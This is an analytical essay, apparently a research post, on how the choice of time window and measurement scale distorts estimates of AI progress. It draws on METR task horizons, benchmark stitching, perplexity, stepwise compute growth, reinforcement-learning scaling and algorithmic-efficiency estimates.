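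Testing every model on the same tasks doesn't keep the slope accurate when an error affects some models more than others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons using only the tasks that METR had kept private, about 85% of the set. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on five public research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR considers the high scores genuine. Even so, a handful of tasks moved the newest point by 0.7 doublings, or about two months of progress at the recent pace, while hardly moving the others.

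The fitting method can also distort part of the scale. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve, the estimated horizons of several models in the 2 to 15 minute range changed substantially, some of them to values outside METR's 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. If a window starts with one of the weaker models, the error is in its first point, where it affects the slope most.

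Errors in estimating task length probably inflate the time horizons of the best models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With that much noise, the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths are overestimated, and models that succeed at them get too much credit. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%.

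A 30% downward correction equals about half a doubling. Suppose only the last model in the window needs this correction, the other horizons are exact, and the true doubling time is 89 days. With eight evenly spaced releases a year, the uncorrected data would give a doubling time of 87 days over a two-year window, 83 days over one year, and 72 days over six months. At 72 days, steady 17-fold annual growth would look like 33-fold growth.

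## How far back can a useful window reach?

Each year added to a measurement window averages out more noise but makes the oldest and newest models harder to compare. A window that opens in 2019, for example, includes models that nobody tests with today's questions and that developers trained differently from newer ones.

### How long a benchmark lasts

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to astronomy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its scores over time. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 led with 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

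The best MMLU score rose by more than 42 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by less than 4 points over the next two years. Someone who relied on MMLU alone would have reported a sharp slowdown in 2024, when growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up.

Harder tests don't necessarily last longer. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026, and Lee thinks models may begin to saturate it within another year or two. Its useful life would then be shorter than MMLU's, which was about four years. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

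A benchmark that saturates within months can't support a two-year window. Anyone who wants a longer one has to join several benchmarks together.

### Joining one benchmark to the next

Ho and colleagues give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They then assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for task horizons. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means that a small gain in ability takes a model from a low score to a high one.

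Here is an invented case with two benchmarks and three models:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | no score |
| Middle | 90% | 10% |
| New | no score | 50% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and, for now, both slopes to 1. Solving the formula for C − D gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)). On the easy test, Old's score of 50% gives it an ability of 0, and Middle's 90% gives it an ability of 2.2. Middle scored 10% on the hard test, which puts its ability 2.2 below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4.4. New scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4.4, which is 4.4 units ahead of Old even though the two never took the same test.

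The whole comparison depends on Middle, which scored near the top of one test and near the bottom of the other. If Middle had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, New's ability would be 5.1. Five percentage points matter much less near the center of the curve, where raising Old's score from 50% to 55% would add only 0.2 to its ability.

The slope of the hard test is a bigger problem. If it were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put New at 3.3, and if it were 0.5, they would put New at 6.6. One shared model isn't enough to determine the slope, but adding a second could be, in principle. If the second model scored 80% on the easy test, it should score about 2%, 5% or 7% on the hard test, depending on whether the slope is 2, 1 or 0.5. On a test of 50 problems, that is the difference between solving one, two or three.

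When benchmarks overlap weakly, an error in the link between them therefore shifts whole groups of models together. Ho and colleagues fix their scale with an old benchmark, WinoGrande, so the error shifts the newer models. The ECI fixes its scale with two recent models, so the error shifts the older ones. Either way, the error changes the measured pace over any window that spans the link but has little effect on windows entirely on one side of it.

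The real data contain many more links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty on large values. The less the data constrain a link, the more the penalty affects the result.

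Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. Scores near the top of an old benchmark cause a similar problem. On MMLU, the formula places GPT-4.1 0.37 units above GPT-4 if the highest achievable score is 100%, but 0.90 units above it if faulty questions limit the score to 93%.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards coding, a long-run index will partly measure that shift.

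### Does every doubling mean the same amount of progress?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Contrary to this assumption, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. They used results from 26 AI systems and a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty mainly from which systems solve it. The model relates difficulty to human time with a curve whose slope can change but which never falls.

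To check the result, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families and predicted how the AI systems would do on them. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, but for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Steady progress can look like a burst if task difficulty stays flat over a range of task lengths. Suppose a series of models improves at a constant rate, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard. The models' task horizons grow steadily up to 2 minutes, jump to 30 minutes, and then grow steadily again. The jump is nearly four doublings, so a window that contains it shows an acceleration that comes entirely from the tasks.

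The flat stretch probably didn't cause the speed-up in 2024, even though METR's frontier crossed it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After a change of units, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Because METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, its published horizons are closer to ability scores than to true task lengths, and they largely leave out the artificial leap.

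The models after o1 also point to a real speed-up. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled three times in just under a year, growing from about 40 to 320 minutes, a span entirely above the flat range. That is roughly 118 days per doubling, compared with 220 days between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Other data support a roughly linear relation overall between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and compared it with human times on METR's tasks. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.81, but the relation could still be flat over part of the range.

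The human times could also distort the scale. METR pays the people it times a bonus for being the fastest, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR describes its payment scheme as pushing times towards a lower bound. If this shortens every time by the same proportion, the slope doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

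ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would seem to take less time than a typical professional needs. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the estimated trend too slow.

### Is any scale the right one?

Test results show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order fits that ranking, and a rescaling can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. For example, the task horizon grew from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That step is larger than all the progress from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 if progress is measured in minutes, but less than a tenth as large if it is measured in doublings.

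The ECI has this problem too, because its distances depend on the S-curve. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 90% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as going from 90% to 98.8%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances.

Suppose that true ability is C and that a test reports g(C), where g is some smooth, rising function. Comparing the pace in two periods then gives

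measured ratio of slopes = true ratio × g′(later) / g′(earlier)

where g′ is how much the reported score rises per unit of true ability. Between neighbouring half-years, models are close together on the scale, so the last factor is usually near 1. Between 2019 and 2026 it could be almost anything. A claim that AI is improving twice as fast as in 2019 therefore depends much more on the scale than a claim that it is improving twice as fast as last year.

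One reply is that many questions don't need a true scale of ability. A forecast of when models will complete month-long software tasks depends on task horizons continuing to grow regularly, whether or not each doubling represents an equal gain in intelligence. This reply works well for forecasts made in the same units as the data, but not for comparing the pace of progress in two distant periods.

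Another reply is that different scales agree. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 between their ability scores and the logarithm of the task horizon. But both scales use a logistic curve, and test designers target the models available at the time, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scales would be.

### The top of METR's task suite

A model that saturates an ordinary benchmark scores near the maximum, but one that saturates METR's suite gets a very uncertain score, because METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Lee reports a range from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

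A calculation with METR's formula shows why the suite becomes less informative. Suppose that all 31 of its tasks of eight hours or more took exactly 12 hours, and that β is 0.86, as in the earlier example. The expected number of successes is then:

| True task horizon | Long tasks solved, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 17.4 |
| 32 hours | 21.7 |
| 64 hours | 25.1 |
| 128 hours | 27.4 |

If a model either always solves a task or always fails it, chance alone moves these counts by two or three tasks. The first doubling adds about four successes, barely more than that, and the doubling from 64 to 128 hours adds only two. METR treats 16 hours as the limit of reliable measurement. Above that, the suite can show that a model is very good but can hardly measure how quickly the next one improves.

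Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this limit applies only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right about the room, but the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches the same limit only about 2.3 doublings later, or roughly seven months at the pace since 2024. A 95% threshold also requires nearly flawless tasks. If a suite had the same share of faulty tasks as MMLU has of faulty questions, even a perfect model would score below 95%.

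METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR usually times about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to $32,000. Many of them would also have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues with a broader set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes some tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some abilities kept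 growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

The new tasks extend the record forward but may not lengthen the window. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks may not follow the straight line that holds up to about 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly between, say, 40 and 200 hours, horizons will jump again, and if it rises steeply, progress will seem to stall. Adding tasks that test judgment also changes what the horizon measures.

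Older models drop out as the task suite changes. When METR introduced its current suite in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old one. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's trend line since 2019 therefore combines results from both suites.

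### A measure with no hardest question

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking how well models predict text. Models learn to do this in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that progress in pretraining will stay informative even as particular benchmarks become obsolete.

To calculate the measure, a developer gives the model text that it didn't see in training and records the probability pᵢ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

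log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower log-perplexity is better. Raising e to this number gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. OpenAI measures it on text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, or a perplexity of 2.5, and a recent model that produced important results in mathematics had about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

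The same text can test both weak and strong models, and it has no list of problems for a model to finish. Pachocki therefore wants AI companies to publish their figures and agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He expects new and powerful abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones.

Log-perplexity still has a floor above zero because some of the text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low that floor is. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 58% if it is 0.65. OpenAI expects progress to look slower near the floor, even as each small gain represents a larger leap in ability.

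Perplexity also doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Writing out a chain of reasoning makes a model much more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, or about 0.08 in total, which is no more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meanwhile, the task horizon of OpenAI's best models grew from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to about six hours with GPT-5.2.

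After February 2026, the fitted decline was 0.156 a year, about seven times the earlier rate. At that pace, new models would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Even with a measure that doesn't run out of questions, researchers still have to choose a time window.

Perplexity doesn't extend the window further back either. The published series starts with GPT-3.5, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from such different text that their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. Companies are also difficult to compare, because each uses its own training data and test text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. That role suits its strengths and gaps better than serving as the main measure would.

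### When old data describe a process that has ended

Even on a perfect scale, old models wouldn't be a good guide to progress under a new training method. Until 2024, most of the gains came from pretraining larger models on more data, but reinforcement learning on reasoning then became a second major source. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. If the new method caused the faster pace, data from 2021 show how quickly models improved without it.

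How much old data to include depends on how long ago the pace changed. The next table uses the earlier example of eight releases a year with independent errors of 2 points. The true pace rises from 8 to 15 index points a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the ECI, and someone fits a single straight line to estimate the new pace. The table gives the errors in that estimate in points a year.

| Time since the change | Window | Error from noise | Error from the old pace | Combined error |
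|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 24 months | 24 months | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 24 months | 36 months | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Six months after a change, the new data are so noisy that including three to six months of older data improves the estimate. Two years after the change, the new data are precise enough that adding a year of older data more than doubles the error.

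Lasting shocks make a short record less reliable, so older data becomes more useful. With the same shocks as before, estimating the pace from the first and last scores gives an error of about 4.0 points a year for both a two-year and a three-year window. The third year reduces the error from shocks by about as much as including the older pace adds.

The best starting date can also differ between kinds of work. In Epoch AI's study, progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that models take without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that set-up, so the older trend may still hold for such tasks, in which case starting the window in 2024 would discard useful data. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI had little chance of detecting an acceleration even if one had happened.

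## How does growth in computing power distort short-window readings?

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Across the industry and over several years, that growth is close to a straight line on a log chart. But a single company's compute grows in steps, because new chips, data centres and large training runs arrive one at a time. A short measurement window will therefore show a stall if it falls between two steps and a leap if it includes one.

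### Why compute arrives in steps

A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Computing power per dollar also grows unevenly. It has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

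Training compute grows in even larger steps. Each generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI couldn't do this again in 2025. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that a run of that size would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of the year, which it also needed for experiments and customers. A hundredfold jump every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. A jump every three years might be feasible, since capacity would need to grow only about fivefold a year.

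Even a tenfold increase in compute can exceed the capacity of a single data centre. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the work over several.

The steps average out over many years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year, for the industry's largest models and for the top models within leading companies.

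### One large run every 18 months

Suppose a company trains one large model every 18 months and its compute grows fivefold a year. Each run then uses 5^1.5, or about 11, times as much compute as the last. Suppose every fivefold increase adds 15 points to the company's score on some index, and the score stays the same between runs. Each new model then adds 22.5 points, so the true pace is 15 points a year.

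| Window | Large runs in it | Pace from first and last day | Pace from a line fitted to every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 or 1 | 0 or 45 | 0 to 67.5 |
| 18 months | 1 | 15 | 0 to 22.5 |
| 36 months | 2 | 15 | 11.3 to 16.9 |

If you compare only the first and last day, two-thirds of six-month windows show no progress, and the rest show three times the true pace. An 18-month window always contains exactly one run, so it shows the true pace. A two-year window is less accurate because it contains either one run or two, which gives 11.3 or 22.5 points a year.

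A line fitted to the company's best score on every day is less reliable over 18 months, because it is nearly flat if the jump falls near either end of the window and too steep if it falls in the middle. Over 36 months, the slope is never off by more than a quarter. Fitting only the record-setting models, as Epoch AI does, avoids this problem, but a window shorter than 18 months can't contain the two such models needed to fit a line.

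The frontier of the whole industry is smoother than a single company's. If four such companies spaced their large runs evenly, a run would arrive every four and a half months, and a six-month window would show either 11.3 or 22.5 points a year. But companies tend to buy each new generation of chips at about the same time, so their large runs may well bunch together.

Real companies also improve their models between large runs, and a large run doesn't guarantee a large improvement. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

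### Borrowed progress

A company can also increase training compute earlier than usual. Claude Mythos Preview came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, it was ahead by about six months of progress at the earlier pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd suggested that Anthropic might have increased training compute unusually sharply for this one model. That would bring later gains forward, but the company couldn't keep raising compute so quickly. His evidence was that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. At the industry's usual pace, a fivefold increase in training compute takes a year.

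If an index normally rises 15 points a year, making six months of progress in two months means a gain of 7.5 points, or a rate of 45 points a year. If the extra four months of progress simply came early, the index then stays flat for four months, until it is back on its old trend line. Measured over the full six months, the rate is 15 points a year.

A level shift looks the same on the day of release, but afterwards the index keeps rising at 15 points a year from its new level and never returns to the old line. A window that ends with the big model can't be used to tell these two cases apart, or to tell either from a lasting speed-up.

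Todd also considered that the result might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, that models might be learning general skills that make long tasks much easier, or that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He found a fluke or an unusually large run most plausible but couldn't rule out the others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration over the longer period since October 2025. An unusually large run could still have brought forward some of the progress seen in a single model within that period.

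### Growth from a low base

A new use of compute can grow extremely fast while it is still a small part of the budget. Until reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning took off in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent about $1 million on the RL phase of its R1 model, while leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining a single model.

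The next table shows what happens when a company keeps multiplying its RL compute by ten, with pretraining fixed at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Early tenfold increases in RL compute add little to total training costs, but later ones raise those costs almost tenfold. In October 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by about a million.

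A tenfold increase in RL compute also raises scores less than a tenfold increase in inference compute, the compute a model uses each time it runs. Ord compared the two using OpenAI's charts for o1. On AIME, a mathematics test, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute raises scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

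It is fairly easy to estimate when RL will take up the whole training compute budget. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* puts typical reasoning phases at 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the largest training runs, and says they grow roughly tenfold every three to five months. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold a year while total training compute grows about fourfold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year. A hundredfold gap closes in ten months and a thousandfold gap in 15. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out, so its growth rate on a log scale falls to a fifth of what it was.

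xAI may have reached this point by July 2025, when it showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind.

Inference compute also had room to grow. In one of Ord's comparisons, RL let a model use about 30 times as many tokens productively, and the longer chains of reasoning contributed more to the improvement than the direct effect of training. But developers pay for inference every time someone uses the model, while they pay for training only once.

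The speed-up after 2024 may have been temporary, because companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning (RL) from almost nothing only once. A window covering only 2024 and 2025 measures progress during that increase. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of spending.

The slowdown hasn't clearly arrived. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put the ECI's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. That figure is an average over the whole period, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely change it, but a sharp one in late 2025 should have lowered it visibly.

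Companies can also return to larger pretraining runs. Data centres kept growing while models grew slowly, so more compute was available relative to the size of each run. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027. A run of that size would be another large step.

Another reply is that companies may find more methods that need little extra compute. *METR Time Horizons* notes that companies made the recent gains without increasing compute any faster than before, so progress may depend less on compute than people believed. Several temporary spurts in a row could add up to a lasting fast trend. But the record since 2024 contains only one clear spurt, which is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

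### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In autumn 2024, news outlets declared that scaling was dead, reporting that AI companies' larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. Two OpenAI releases in 2025 seemed to confirm this.

GPT-4.5, released in February, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it, compared with $5 for GPT-4o. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

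Pretraining had worked about as well as anyone should have expected, though. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta had released all eight within eight months, so differences in method should have mattered little. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the resulting trend. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly because o1 and other reasoning models had reached high scores with less compute.

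GPT-5 followed in August. Its stronger versions were clearly the best models in their classes, according to *GPT 5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*, yet people in Washington were quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AI wouldn't improve much more.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a different reason for the apparent stall. GPT-5 was probably the first GPT to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's rough example, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new reasoning methods could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

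OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But it would have needed more experiments, more training data and more time, and rivals such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. Although the final run was smaller, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

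The slowdown in training compute extended well beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models.

Meanwhile, progress in capabilities sped up. The ECI's faster trend begins with the first reasoning models in September 2024, around the time of the headlines. METR's task horizon doubled three times in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI found that, on the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

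The pessimism had some basis. The task horizon had grown by only half a doubling between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so someone looking back in autumn 2024 would have seen a slow stretch that had only just ended. The ECI also rose at only half its recent pace between April and October 2025, around the release of GPT-5, before speeding up again. But the pessimists were wrong to treat a pause in the growth of one input, pretraining compute, as evidence that capabilities had stopped improving.

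### If compute growth slows

A lasting slowdown in compute would be a different matter. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what it would do to METR's task horizon. Becker works at METR. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Y is the task horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The function F converts training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency into a task horizon. In the second equation, experiments improve the algorithms, but a positive b means that each further improvement is harder to find.

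Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^b. For this rate to stay constant, A^b must grow as fast as E^λ, so efficiency grows at λ/b times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of total research compute

with growth measured on a log scale. Here γ is the percentage increase in the task horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Both the task horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2018 to 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the task horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

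They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, models reach a one-month task horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If growth in computing power halves on a certain date, a milestone that was expected two years after that date arrives four years after it, and one that was expected five years after it arrives ten years after it.

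To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. They estimated most of the task horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after they adjusted for the balance between model size and training data. The relationship levelled off slightly at the top. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for a one-week task horizon from two years to seven.

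Their central version also treats compute as the only input to research on algorithms, so it rules out AI systems speeding up progress through their own research without more compute. When they added human researchers as an input, halving only the growth of compute still reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

The rule fits the years since 2024 badly. The paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/b imply that the task horizon grows at 0.89 times the rate of compute on a log scale. Compute would therefore have to grow about 25-fold a year to produce the 17-fold yearly growth that METR measured from 2024, but Epoch AI's figure for compute growth is fivefold. If the difference came from catching up from a low starting point, the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth may return, and the forecast delays may be about right. If it came from better algorithms that companies can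 keep finding without faster compute growth, the delays are probably too long.

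## How do algorithmic gains and long research cycles distort short-window readings?

Growth in compute explains only part of the rise in AI capabilities. Researchers attribute the rest to better algorithms and training data, which let a developer reach the same score with less compute. They can't observe this gain directly, so they estimate how much improvement the extra compute would have produced and count the remainder as software progress. Over a short window, that remainder can swing from almost nothing to a very large gain, even when the rate at which scores improve changes only moderately.

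### Estimating efficiency from scores, compute and dates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then added the publication date. Each year of progress multiplies N and D by fixed factors, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is the product of the two factors.

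By this method, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.3). The formula assumes one constant rate for the whole period, and the paper warns that it is unreliable for shorter time scales.

In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues applied the same idea to their combined ability scores, using a simpler formula:

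ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because Meta trained all the models in a family the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 50, mainly because k differed so much between the three families.

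A little algebra shows why k matters so much. Suppose ability at the frontier rises by g a year and the logarithm of training compute rises by c. Compute then explains k × c of the gain, and software explains the rest. Dividing the rest by k converts it back into compute:

ln(yearly efficiency gain) = g/k − c

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the average k implies that efficiency grew 5.9-fold a year. The Llama 2 value of 0.20 implies 3.5-fold growth, and the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 implies 22-fold. The estimate is higher when k is smaller because compute then accounts for less of the frontier's rise and software for more.

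An error in g has a similar effect, and short windows produce large errors in g. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, rose at half its usual pace between April and October 2025 and at one and a half times its usual pace over the next six months. Halving g in the formula gives an efficiency gain of 14% a year, while raising it by half gives a 30-fold gain. The formula turns ordinary unevenness in releases into a huge change in apparent software progress, when actual progress probably varied much less.

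### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in December 2025. Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score levels, he tracked the least training compute that any model had used so far to reach it.

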